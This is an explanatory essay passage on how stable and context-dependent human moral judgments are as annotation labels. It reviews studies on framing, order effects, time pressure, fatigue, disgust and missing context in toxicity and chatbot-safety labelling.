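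For three of the four training sessions, models of the least stable people also became less accurate as those people judged more cases after the session. Leaving out the hard cases would not be a good solution. Boerstler and colleagues note that those cases reveal the most about how a person weighs one consideration against another, while easy pairs reveal very little because almost everyone answers them the same way.

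#### Who stayed to the end

The larger study's results leave out most of its participants. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, 404 of those completed at least three sessions, and only 132 completed all five. Boerstler and colleagues recruited 82 people for their second study and analysed the 52 who answered at least half of the cases. People who return for several sessions of about 22 minutes and keep passing the checks are probably more careful than those who leave. If so, these studies underestimate how unstable ordinary crowdworkers' answers would be. Keswani and colleagues could have tested this on the people who left, since every session contained each repeated pair twice, but they report results only for the 404.

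### Changing only the wording or the order

In both kidney studies, the researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients' left and right positions so that people would not recognise the repeated pairs. Some participants may have changed their answers because of the layout. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong kept the order of their dilemmas fixed, so a new order cannot explain why participants reversed their answers. Other researchers deliberately change the order or wording to see how much these irrelevant factors can change people's verdicts.

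The best-known example is a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. In it, a disease will kill 600 people unless the authorities act. One group of participants chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. A second group chose between the same options described as deaths. Either 400 people would die, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In the first group, 72% chose the certain option, compared with 22% in the second.

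McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 146 experiments of this kind with 49,564 participants. They measured the effect with *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary. When different people saw each wording, *d* was 0.50, which corresponds to 50% of people approving of an act under one wording and roughly 70% under the other. When the same people saw both wordings, *d* was 0.67, but it was calculated with a different standard deviation, so the two figures are not comparable.

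Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, probably because journals are less likely to publish them. After a correction for this, *d* for the studies with separate groups fell to 0.22, which would move approval from 50% to roughly 60%. The corrected figure is an estimate, since nobody knows what the missing studies found. The effect was about the same online as in person, so it should apply to people who work online. It is less clear how well it applies to other moral questions, because most of the results came from the disease problem or a variant of it.

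The order of cases can also change people's verdicts, which is a concern when annotators judge dozens in a row. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, collected many examples. In a 1996 experiment, participants read two versions of a story in which a man called Nick lies to sell a car that is likely to break down. Of those who first read the version with a stranger as the buyer and later the one with a friend, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse, compared with 66% of those who read them in the opposite order. In another study, 94% of people thought it acceptable to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one if they judged that case first, but only 78% did if they had just considered pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Verdicts on the footbridge case hardly changed with the order.

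Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, found that effects like these were not always large and sometimes did not occur. *Reliability of Moral Decision Making*, a trolley experiment with 1,040 people, found no significant difference in people's choices. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found order effects just as large in professional philosophers, so philosophical training does not seem to protect against these effects.

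### Do most verdicts stay put?

Demaree-Cotton uses the same kind of evidence to defend moral judgment. She argues that if the order of the car stories moves the result from 88% to 66%, it changes the verdict of about 22% of people and leaves the other 78% unchanged. Across the significant effects in her survey, about 80% of verdicts on average would have stayed the same. She thinks that is probably reliable enough for a moral judgment to deserve some initial trust. She also expects smaller effects for everyday questions on which people have firm views, because the experiments mostly use strange dilemmas with no obvious answer.

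McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between two groups does not show how many individuals would change their verdict. Demaree-Cotton's calculation assumes that the order pushes everyone it affects in the same direction. If it pushes some people one way and some the other, their changes partly cancel out in the totals. In the car example, anywhere from 22% to 46% of people could change their verdict. At the upper limit, 34% would move from "worse" to "not worse" and 12% the other way. So at most 78% of verdicts would have stayed the same.

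Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested this directly in *Moral framing effects within subjects* by showing each person both versions. They studied four types of framing effect and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. Neither side has shown that moral judgments in general are unreliable, and the 99% stability of the easy kidney pairs suggests that many are very steady. How reliable a judgment needs to be also depends on the stakes. An error rate of 20% may be tolerable in a survey about rude remarks but not in a tool that ranks transplant patients.

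People can also correct some of their own inconsistencies. In the main experiment in *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. They gave the two cases different ratings in 62% of the pairs, but this counts even one-point differences, and the average gap was only about one point. When participants judged the cases again, they removed the inconsistency in 46% of the inconsistent pairs and made it worse in 7%. They resolved 52% of inconsistent pairs when both cases appeared on the same screen, compared with 38% when the cases appeared separately. *Fallible but improvable* argues that flawed first answers are therefore not enough reason to dismiss people's moral judgments as unreliable. That is a fair conclusion about people, but a dataset that asks each question once contains only their first answers. Making two ratings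 match also does not make them right, since a person can just as easily change the better one.

### Steady but mistaken

Repeating a question in the same words will not reveal a framing effect. If a labelling task always describes medical choices in terms of deaths, the wording may bias annotators in the same direction every time. Their answers could be stable and still differ from those they would have given if the choices had been described in terms of lives saved.

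A person can have a response stability of 100% by always giving the kidney to the thinner patient. In Keswani and colleagues' study, people whose choices depended on fewer features gave more stable answers. Among those who completed all five sessions, the more stable participants also tended, on one of three measures, to overstate how many features they had used. A company that kept only its most consistent annotators might therefore favour people who ignore much of what they read.

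## Experiments on time pressure, fatigue and mood

Asking people the same question twice can show that their answers change, but not whether haste, tiredness or mood caused the change. To test this, psychologists randomly assign people to different conditions and give everyone the same cases to judge. Some participants answer against a clock, while others have to wait before answering. Some must keep a string of digits in mind as they judge, a technique called cognitive load. Others first do a tiring task, go without sleep or drink something disgusting. An ideal judge would give the same verdicts in every condition. Because assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike on average, so a clear difference between their verdicts suggests that the condition caused it.

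Researchers designed most of these experiments to test a theory of the psychologist Joshua Greene, not to study annotators. The theory says that quick, automatic reactions favour moral rules such as the ban on killing, while slower deliberation favours whatever saves the most lives. The researchers therefore usually give participants a dilemma in which killing one person saves several, and measure how many approve of the killing. If Greene is right, hurried and distracted people should approve less often.

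### Answering against the clock

Early support came from two small experiments by Suter and Hertwig, reported in *Time and moral judgment* (2011). In one, 67 people had either a short or a long fixed time to answer. In the other, 80 people were told either to answer quickly or to deliberate. Faster answers were less favourable to killing, but only in dilemmas where someone must manhandle an innocent person and use them as a means of saving the rest, as in the footbridge case. Experiments with 30 or 40 people per group can reliably detect only large effects, and small studies that do find an effect tend to overestimate its size.

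*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) reports a much larger test with 1,413 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Of these, 1,102 took part in the time-pressure experiment. Half had to judge each of four dilemmas within 35 seconds, and the other half had to wait 35 seconds before answering.

| Dilemma | The act that costs one life | Approved, 35-second limit | Approved, 35-second wait |
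|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Diverting a trolley from five workmen towards one | 66% | 59% |
| Footbridge | Pushing a stranger in front of the trolley | 25% | 15% |
| Fumes | Diverting deadly fumes from three patients towards one | 59% | 55% |
| Lifeboat | Throwing a dying passenger out of a sinking boat | 46% | 51% |
| Average | | 48.6% | 45.3% |

A gap as large as the one between the two averages would arise by chance about one time in ten, so Tinghög and colleagues concluded that time pressure had no general effect. But the effects in individual dilemmas went in opposite directions, so they partly cancelled out in the averages. Hurried people were clearly more willing to push the stranger off the footbridge, the reverse of what Suter and Hertwig had found, and somewhat more willing to divert the trolley. They were less willing to throw the passenger overboard, although that result was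 borderline.

It is also unclear how much the time limit rushed people. The footbridge dilemma and its question total about 120 words and take nearly half a minute to read. A 35-second limit therefore leaves perhaps six seconds to decide, yet the published counts imply that only about 4% of the hurried group failed to answer a given dilemma. The researchers did confirm that time pressure made people more impulsive on a separate puzzle about jellybeans, but that puzzle had a seven-second limit.

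The remaining 311 participants, all students in Sweden, took part in an experiment on mental load. Those in the load group had to ignore distracting words during a seven-minute video, and some also had to remember seven-digit numbers while judging the dilemmas. The load group approved of 46.0% of the killings, compared with 50.7% in the control group. This time the difference was in the direction Greene's theory predicts, but it too was small enough to be chance.

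### Sixty-eight studies together

A meta-analysis published in 2024 combined 68 studies of this kind, with 14,003 participants. It covers time limits, cognitive load, "depletion" (tiring or stressing people) and "induction" (prompting them to think carefully or to trust their gut). It reports the results as *g*, which is the *d* used for the framing experiments, corrected for small samples. A positive *g* means that people with more opportunity to think were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, as Greene's theory predicts.

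The pooled *g* was 0.06 (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12), which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. An effect of 0.06 would move approval from 50% to about 52%, and one at the top of the interval would move it to about 55%.

Even this small figure is probably too high. Chance should push the results of small studies above the average about as often as below it, but this literature contains almost no small studies with negative results, most likely because of the publication bias that also affected the framing experiments. One standard correction balances the two sides by adding imaginary mirror images of the surplus positive studies. Here it added 17, and *g* fell to −0.02 (interval −0.09 to 0.05). A second method gave −0.11, which would mean that thinking makes people *less* willing to sacrifice one person, but this method is known to overcorrect. The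 few results from theses and other work outside peer-reviewed journals averaged −0.05, compared with 0.08 in the peer-reviewed studies.

One finding does favour Greene's theory. In studies where researchers confirmed that their manipulation worked, for instance by checking that the hurried group answered faster, *g* was 0.11, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.21. Failed manipulations could be diluting the overall average, though studies with a successful check did not differ significantly from the rest and may suffer from the same publication bias.

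Depletion had a larger effect than cognitive load or induction, but the effect was not clearly above zero. Six of the ten depletion studies had fewer than 80 participants, and publication bias distorts results most in studies that small. Studies that combined several manipulations had a slightly negative average effect (−0.09), although they should have had the strongest effect.

The breakdown by participants is more relevant to annotation. Students showed an effect of 0.15, significantly larger than that of online workers, whose average effect was not distinguishable from zero. Nobody had predicted this difference, so it may be a fluke of dividing the data in many ways. It is also possible that people who do online tasks for money answer quickly whatever the instructions, so a deadline would barely change how long they spend. In that case, the finding would not be evidence that deadlines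 are harmless.

### Tiredness and lost sleep

*Moral fatigue* (Timmons and Byrne, 2018) reports the two largest fatigue experiments in the meta-analysis, with 196 and 187 participants. People who had just finished a tiring mental task were less likely to say that killing one person to save five was permissible, but only when the question focused on the killing rather than on saving the five. If the finding holds up, the effect of fatigue depends on how the question is worded, and a tired annotator asked whether a reply is harmful might judge differently from one asked whether it is helpful. However, in *Mental fatigue increases utilitarian moral judgments during COVID-19*, a survey of 4,042 people, those who reported more mental fatigue were more willing to put the greater good first in dilemmas about the pandemic. Despite the paper's title, a survey cannot show that fatigue was the cause.

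Sleep researchers have tested more extreme tiredness on fewer people. In *The effects of 53 hours of sleep deprivation on moral judgment* (2007), 26 adults judged dilemmas when rested and again after two nights awake in an army laboratory. Without sleep, they took longer over emotional dilemmas, such as those about harming someone directly, but not over the others. Those who had scored high on a test of emotional intelligence changed less in their willingness to accept solutions that went against their moral beliefs. Some later papers report no change in overall verdicts, while others report a general rise in approval.

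Everyone in that study took the rested test first, so any change could come partly from seeing dilemmas a second time. *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices* suggests this can happen. In that experiment, 60 students judged dilemmas twice in one day, some of them after a nap. Their evaluations were more severe the second time, but their choices stayed the same with or without the nap.

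Losing one night's sleep seems to have little effect on moral verdicts. Tempesta, Couyoumdjian and colleagues (2012) found in *The impact of one night of sleep deprivation on moral judgments* that people who had missed a night's sleep answered the less emotional dilemmas faster but were no more willing to accept moral violations. *Association of natural sleep with moral utilitarianism* reports six surveys of ordinary sleep, with 582 participants in the United States, Britain and France, and found only a weak link between how people slept and how they judged such dilemmas. The newest experiment, *Nighttime Ethics* (2026), compared choices made between 3 and 5 in the morning with those made between 3 and 5 in the afternoon. Participants were sleepier at night but chose no differently in a version of the trolley problem that affected other people's real payments. They did cheat more on a die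 roll when nobody else lost by it. Cheating for personal gain differs from judging a case, but it could affect annotators whose pay depends on what they report.

Sleep loss may change how people reason even when it doesn't change their verdicts. Sunde, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work*, had 30 young adults, mostly students, work simulated night shifts in Norway. At 3:30 a.m., they read five dilemmas and rated how much each of 12 considerations mattered to the decision. The test score is the share of their top-ranked considerations that appeal to general principles of justice rather than to rules or self-interest. The average score was about 51% by day and 46% at night.

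Practice may have raised the daytime scores in that experiment, because the daytime session always came last. The test also assumes that appealing to principles is more mature than appealing to rules, which not every moral philosopher would accept. Still, a study that recorded only people's verdicts would not detect a five-point drop in a score based on the reasons they consider important.

### Disgust and other moods

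Disgust attracted more attention than any other mood because it seemed to make people harsher. In the four experiments of *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (2008), participants smelled something foul, sat in a filthy room, recalled a disgusting experience or watched a disgusting video. In each experiment, disgust made at least some of them judge other people's conduct more severely, even though its source had no bearing on that conduct.

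The most dramatic result came from Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz in 2011. They gave 57 people a bitter herbal tonic, fruit punch or water, then asked them to rate how wrong various acts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The tonic group judged the acts more harshly than the water group, with a *d* of 1.09, which means the average person who drank the tonic would be harsher than about 86% of those who drank water. But the analysis included only 15 people who drank the tonic.

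Landy and Goodwin then combined 50 published and unpublished experiments in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015). The average effect was *d* = 0.11, and it fell to −0.01 after a correction for publication bias. They consider even 0.11 an upper limit, because many of the experiments had other flaws that could have produced a difference. The effect was strongest for tastes and smells, so the bitter drink could still have been a special case.

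In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the drink experiment in eleven studies at universities in the United States and Europe, with 1,137 people in total. They used the original stories, including ones about a man who eats his dead dog, a politician who takes bribes and a student who steals library books. The pooled effects were much smaller than the original ones, and all their confidence intervals included zero. In one analysis, people who drank the tonic were harsher than those who drank water but no harsher than those who drank punch, which is hard to explain by disgust.

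Other unpleasant conditions may still affect moral judgment. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had people judge offences with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or water at room temperature. The ice water produced the most severe judgments, especially of moderate offences. This result comes from one laboratory, and the disgust literature is a good reason to wait for a replication before relying on it. There is less research on cheerfulness. Valdesolo and DeSteno reported in 2006 that a good mood made people more willing to push the man off the footbridge, but a later experiment found that the effect of mood depended on how the researchers framed the question.

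### Errors that leave the average unchanged

These results are good evidence that haste, tiredness and disgust do not push most people's verdicts far in one direction. In the four-part model of a label, they seem to add little shared bias, at least in the cases researchers have tested, but they could still add a great deal of occasion noise.

Suppose that 45% of careful people approve of an act, and that a deadline turns a third of all answers into coin tosses. The approval rate under the deadline is then

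2/3 × 45% + 1/3 × 50% = 46.7%

A third of the labels would be worthless, yet the average would move by less than two points, about half the gap that Tinghög and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. Guessing would be easier to detect in a case where nearly everyone agrees. It cannot fully explain their results, because it would have lowered approval in the switch dilemma towards 50%, and approval rose. But the averages can't rule out that some participants guessed. A better test would give the same people the same cases several times, as the kidney studies did, and put half of the people under a deadline.

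Averages can also hide poor reading, since someone who skims a dilemma may miss how many people would die or who is responsible for the danger. To detect this, researchers change a relevant feature of the case and see whether the verdict changes. Twelve studies in the 2024 meta-analysis, with 2,577 participants, included extra dilemmas in which the harmful act would do more harm than good. A person who approves of killing whether or not it does more good than harm is not responding to the consequences. Opportunity to think raised responsiveness to consequences by a *g* of 0.11, but the interval ran from −0.01 to 0.23, so the true effect may be zero.

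A more elaborate method, the CNI model, uses four versions of every story. In two of them a moral norm forbids the act, and in the other two a norm requires it. Within each pair, the act does more good than harm in one version and more harm than good in the other. The model estimates three probabilities from the pattern of answers. *C* is the probability that a verdict follows the consequences. *N* is the probability that it follows the norm, given that it does not follow the consequences. *I* is the probability that the person favours doing nothing, given that the verdict follows neither.

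Kroneisen and Steghaus (2021), in *The influence of decision time on sensitivity for consequences, moral norms*, used this method to compare a deadline with a delay. Among 199 people, the deadline lowered *C* and left the other two numbers unchanged, a loss that an average verdict can miss. They did not find this effect in a second experiment, in which they told 168 people either to take their time or to answer intuitively, but this was a weak test because the two groups' response times did not differ as intended. In two experiments by other researchers, a hard memory task made people more inclined to do nothing and did not affect their sensitivity to norms or consequences.

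What people think about may matter more than how long they think. Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, asked some participants to go with their gut and others to think of reasons that would justify their answers. Thinking about reasons raised *N* from 0.40 to 0.49 in an experiment with 165 people on MTurk, from 0.56 to 0.62 in one with 249 students in a laboratory, and from 0.61 to 0.67 in one with 503 people on Prolific. It had no consistent effect on *C* or *I*. The groups spent about the same time on the dilemmas once the researchers left out a few extremely slow participants. On Prolific, a third group who stopped to think about their *intuitions* were no more sensitive to norms than the group who went with their gut.

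The standard measure, approval of acts that break a norm but do more good than harm, did not change significantly in any of the three experiments. The model's formula explains why:

P(approve) = *C* + (1 − *C*) × (1 − *N*) × (1 − *I*)

This gives 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.52 = 0.45 for the MTurk participants who relied on intuition, and 0.19 + 0.81 × 0.51 × 0.56 = 0.42 for those who thought about reasons. A clear change in how people judged moved the usual score by only three percentage points, partly because the second group was also slightly more inclined to act.

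Another possible explanation for the effect is that participants in the reasons group knew they would have to explain themselves at the end, while the others knew they would not. Expecting to justify an answer to a researcher could make people keep to accepted norms, whether or not it improves their thinking. Critics of the model also argue that some of its stories are ambiguous, so a low score may reflect a different reading of the case rather than a lack of concern for norms. Its creators defended it in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* (2020). The distinction matters less for annotation, since a label based on a misreading is bad whatever the annotator cares about.

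In Ng and colleagues' experiments, 12 of the 48 dilemmas described an act that broke a norm and did more harm than good, which would be wrong under almost any moral theory. Among people who answered intuitively, the MTurk participants approved of 3.1 of the 12 on average, compared with 1.8 for the students and 1.6 for the Prolific participants. The MTurk participants had all passed two attention checks. The three groups differ in many ways, and some people may have had odd but sincere reasons, but careless reading is an obvious possible explanation.

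A distracted annotator may find it harder to think of reasons for a judgment. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* reports a preregistered experiment with 1,686 people, in which those under mental load were less likely to give reasons for a moral judgment they had made. Moods may also have effects that the disgust experiments could not detect. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research with the CNI model, reports that happiness and envy unrelated to the case lower sensitivity to norms, that guilt raises it, and that stress makes people favour inaction. The claim about disgust also looked convincing at first, and many of these findings have had far less scrutiny than it has.

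Nearly all the experiments on time pressure and fatigue use dilemmas about killing one person to save others. Most people can understand such a case in half a minute and react strongly to it. Many annotation tasks are less dramatic but take more work. A rater may have to check a long reply for a false claim before she can tell whether the reply is harmful. A deadline might leave her too little time to notice that medical advice is dangerous, even if it hardly affects her view that dangerous advice is wrong.

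## Experiments that add or withhold facts about the case

Offering someone a cup of coffee is friendly. Offering one to a toddler is irresponsible, unless the toddler is playing tea party and the coffee is imaginary, in which case it is friendly again. An annotator who sees only the words "offering someone a cup of coffee" will probably picture an adult and a real drink, and approve. The label then records the approval but not the assumptions. An ideal judge would know the facts and would not have to assume them.

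More facts don't always bring a verdict closer to the ideal one. Someone who knows about the toddler but not the game knows more than the annotator, yet gives a worse answer. So when extra facts change people's verdicts in an experiment, we learn that the earlier verdicts depended on assumptions, but not whether the new ones are better.

### People rarely notice what is missing

Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, gave 1,261 people on Prolific an article about a school whose water supply was drying up, and asked whether it should merge with another school. A control group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral fact. Everyone else read the neutral fact and the arguments for one side only. In the control group, 55% recommended a merger, compared with about 88% of those who read only the arguments for it and 23% of those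 who read only the arguments against.

People with half the facts rated their information as adequate as often as the control group did, and they were slightly more confident in their answer (71 on a scale of 100, against 65). Half of them then read the missing arguments. About a third of those readers changed their recommendation, and as a group the readers then favoured merging about as often as the control group. The choice was practical rather than moral, and the researchers knew exactly which facts they had held back. But the result suggests that annotators will seldom complain that a case gives them too little information to judge.

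Voters on Reddit seldom ask for more information either. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, collected 32,766 stories and 626,714 votes from the site's forum for quarrels, where one party to the quarrel tells each story. Voters can blame the author, the other party, everyone or nobody, or ask for more information. In a sample of 2,500 stories, only 2.1% of votes asked for more. The true share is probably a little higher, because when the researchers checked the program that extracted the votes, it had missed about a fifth of these requests.

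About 54% of votes blamed the other party and 30% blamed the author. This difference could arise because authors slant their stories, or because people turn to the forum after someone has criticised them unfairly. Nobody recorded the other party's account, so we can't tell from the data which explanation is right. In one story, the author shuts the door on a salesperson before he can speak. All seven voters blamed the salesperson, and none asked whether the house had a no-soliciting sign.

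People who post their stories sometimes add details after readers question them. Lourie and colleagues kept only the original text in *Scruples*, because later edits might have revealed the verdict to a model. Late voters may therefore have judged a fuller story than the one in the dataset. The researchers also reduced the stories to short phrases, paired the phrases at random, and asked MTurk workers which act in each pair was less ethical. All five workers who saw one pair thought it worse to ask a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. They would presumably have answered differently if told that the roommate was allergic to parsley. *Scruples* has only one version of each story, so it cannot be used to measure how many verdicts would change with more facts.

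### Questions whose answers would change the verdict

Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) came closer to measuring this in *ClarifyDelphi*. They worked with Delphi, an early moral-judgment model, now long out of date, that rated short descriptions of acts as good, okay or bad. Their own system, ClarifyDelphi, generates a question about each description. In their example of the coffee and the toddler, "Who did you offer it to?" is a useful question because the answer could change the verdict, while the answer to "When did you offer it?" probably could not.

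To train the system, they had a second model imagine two answers to each question, one that would strengthen the usual verdict and one that would weaken it. Delphi then judged the act again with each answer added, and ClarifyDelphi earned a reward of

reward = JSD(*P*ₛ, *P*𝓌)

where *P*ₛ and *P*𝓌 are the probabilities Delphi gave to good, okay and bad after the strengthening and the weakening answer. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero if both answers leave Delphi with the same view, and highest if they make it certain of different verdicts.

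The researchers then tested the questions on people. MTurk workers read a situation, gave their verdict, and said whether they could think of an answer to the question that would weaken their verdict, and one that would strengthen it. For ClarifyDelphi's questions, they could think of a weakening answer 47% of the time and a strengthening answer 73% of the time. Plain "why" questions did nearly as well, at 41% and 60%.

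So nearly half of these everyday verdicts depended on a fact that the worker could name once asked about it. The usual assumption may be true in most real cases, so this doesn't mean that half of the verdicts were wrong. The figure could also be too low, because each worker considered only one question about each situation and a different question might have mattered more. Delphi changed its verdict for 25% of the imagined answers, but this is weaker evidence about people, since a rival method produced more reversals in Delphi (33%) with questions that people found less consequential.

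Sometimes the verdict depends on a single number. For *A Perspectivist Corpus of Numbers in Social Judgements*, May, Flek and Welch (2024) took 898 statements that contained a number and asked 30 MTurk workers over what range of numbers the verdict would stay the same. The average overlap between two people's ranges was 0.39, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical ranges). One statement condemned offering $1,500 less than a car was worth. One worker applied the verdict to discounts of $1,000 to $2,000, and another to any discount of $1,000 or more. Neither knew the car's price, although $1,500 is half the price of a $3,000 car and 2.5% of the price of a $60,000 one.

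### Comments with and without the conversation

In the most direct experiments, people label the same online comment with and without the messages that came before it. "Keep the hell out" looks hostile until the reader learns that it answers a question about a film's title. The labels, "toxic" or "abusive", are close to the "harmful" label that chatbot developers use.

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two separate groups of crowdworkers, one of which also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP*, had the same pool of MTurk workers label 8,018 tweets twice, about three months apart, once with the earlier part of the thread and once without. The film example comes from Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues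 (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*. They took 10,000 comments, each already labelled in isolation by ten people, and showed them to five new people along with the previous comment. The share of tweets that changed comes from *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021), which re-examined the Twitter data.

| Study | Comments | Labels that changed | Direction when people saw the conversation |
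|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 | 5% | 9 towards toxic, 4 away |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 | 12% | Share judged abusive fell from 18% to 10% |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 | 5% | Mostly away from toxic |

The Wikipedia result looks like an exception, and chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as nine to four about a quarter of the time. But Pavlopoulos and colleagues also had crowdworkers label 10,000 comments in isolation and a different 10,000 with context. The crowdworkers labelled 0.6% of the first set toxic and 1.5% of the second, a difference far too large to be chance. One possible cause is a question the researchers added to make sure people read the earlier comment. It asked whether that comment was more or less toxic than the one to be labelled, which may have put people on the lookout for toxicity.

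The effect of context probably also depends on the type of conversation. Wikipedia editors are mostly polite on the surface, so context can reveal that "Great argument!" is sarcastic. Friends on Twitter swear at one another, and the thread can show that no one is upset. In the study by Menini and colleagues, the correlation between swearing and the abusive label was 0.77 when annotators saw tweets in isolation and 0.39 when they saw them in their thread. Annotators who saw only the isolated tweets seem to have relied on swear words in place of the facts they lacked.

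Even so, the fall from 18% to 10% may exaggerate the effect. The researchers could still find 55% of the tweets that an earlier project had labelled harmless, but only 39% of those it had labelled abusive, because users had deleted many and Twitter had suspended some accounts. The swearing that remained online may have been unusually good-natured. Some of the changes were also mistakes. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* reports that one of its authors went through the changed labels and thought context had no particular importance in 31% of cases.

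In the third study, 24% of comments received a lower toxicity score with context and 10% a higher one, where the score is the share of people who called the comment toxic. The difference in the number of annotators explains part of this gap. If people occasionally call a harmless comment toxic by mistake, ten people rating it without context have twice as many chances to make that mistake as five rating it with context. The score would then fall about twice as often as it rose, even if context made no difference. Context probably did have some effect, because fewer comments scored above 20% when people saw the previous comment, and occasional mistakes would not produce that.

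All three experiments gave annotators only earlier messages as context. They left out who the speakers were, how they knew each other and how the target reacted, so they measure the effect of only one of many kinds of missing information.

### Newer studies, and judges that are not people

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to chatbots in *CASE-Bench*. They asked people whether it would be safe for a chatbot to answer a harmful-looking request, and varied the context of the request. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's summary, the dataset pairs each of 450 requests with one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 crowdworkers judged each combination. Context clearly affected their judgments (*p* < 0.0001). However, with that many judgments, even a modest effect would reach this level of significance, and the researchers wrote the contexts to push judgments in opposite directions.

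Facts about the user can matter as much as facts about the request. In *Safe for Whom* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), three chatbots gave advice on health and money, and a judge scored its safety from 1 to 7. The advice scored about 5 when the judge knew nothing about the user. The same advice scored about 3 when the judge read that the user was highly vulnerable, for example because of debt, illness and isolation, and 5 or 6 when the user had few such problems. Giving the chatbot up to five personal facts in the user's question did not fully close the gap.

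The judge in that study was an OpenAI model, and Kempermann and colleagues did not check its scores against those of people. This could matter a good deal, because added facts may affect AI judges and people differently. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) asked people and AI models to choose the better of two chatbots' answers, with or without up to ten facts about the person asking, such as whether someone who asks if coffee is healthy has high blood pressure. The facts raised agreement among people by 3 to 5 percentage points. The AI judges switched their overall preference in all three match-ups between chatbots, while people switched theirs in none, though individual people's choices may have changed in both directions and cancelled out.

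So an AI judge may overstate how strongly human annotators would react to the same facts. Much of the newest work nonetheless relies on AI judges. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) repeats the toxicity experiment with Claude models as labellers, and *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice* (2026) scores real health conversations with and without the user's health profile. One type of dangerous reply it lists gives a pregnant user a specific medication dose without advising them to consult a professional. A rater who did not know about the pregnancy might see nothing wrong with it.

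### Which details should matter?

Psychologists have changed many details of the dilemmas in which one death saves several people. A review of 53 articles found 36 factors that affected how often people approved of the sacrifice. About half of the studies changed the state of the judge, for example with alcohol or stress. The others changed the case or its presentation.

The average effect was a *g* of 0.36, enough to move approval from 50% to about 64%. This is almost certainly too high, because the reviewers found signs of publication bias and 37 of the 53 articles reported effects only for some kinds of dilemma. Effects in the review ranged from 0.28 to 0.41 for factors that interfere with deliberation, such as time pressure and mental load, but the effect of time to think was 0.06 or less in the later analysis of 68 experiments. The length of the list is therefore better evidence than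 the size of the effects.

Some of the 36 are easy to sort. An ideal judge would weigh how badly the victims will be hurt and ignore whether the text is in a foreign language, whether the prose is flowery and whether the room is cold. Others are harder, such as whether the death is a means of saving the others or a side effect. People approve less often when it is a means. Someone who thinks only consequences matter will call this a bias, while many philosophers regard the distinction as one of the most important facts in the case. People also dispute whether it should matter that the victim is the judge's brother, because they disagree about whether impartiality rules out special duties to family.

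Sorting the factors is therefore a moral judgment in itself, which is Firth's problem with lists of relevant facts in a practical form.

### Written cases and real ones

A written dilemma also leaves out what a person on the scene would see and hear. In 2018, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets tested whether this matters. They told participants that a machine was about to give a painful electric shock to five mice in a cage, unless the participant pressed a button to send the shock to a single mouse in another cage. The machine never delivered a shock, but participants did not know that. Only 16% refused to press the button, compared with 34% of people who read about the same situation and said what they would do. Participants' answers to a set of standard written dilemmas did not predict who would press the button, although they predicted some of what people thought and felt about the decision.

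Plunkett and Greene replied in 2019 that this misunderstands the purpose of trolley dilemmas, which is to show how people think about moral conflicts rather than to forecast what they will do. That is a fair defence of the psychology, but it does not help a developer who wants labels that hold up in real situations. Hypothetical answers may differ from real behaviour partly because the scenarios lack detail. In 2012, FeldmanHall and colleagues found that people were more willing to let someone else receive shocks in exchange for money when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical. As the researchers added detail to the written version, the answers moved closer to the real choices.

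However, what people do in real situations is a poor guide to what an ideal judge would decide. A person who could earn money by letting a stranger suffer has better information than someone reading about it, but she also has a much larger stake, so her choice may be further from an impartial judge's than the reader's is. These experiments show that written cases and real ones can produce different answers, but they don't show which answer is better.

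### Three kinds of missing fact

The task designer could supply some of the missing facts because they are already recorded, such as the earlier messages in a thread or the age a user has told the chatbot. Supplying them takes time and money, and annotators may not read them. In trial runs, Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that people who were shown more of a conversation tended to ignore it altogether. Xenos and colleagues trained a program to predict which comments people would judge differently in context, so that annotators would need to read the earlier messages only for those. The 250 comments it selected included more context-sensitive ones than a random 250.

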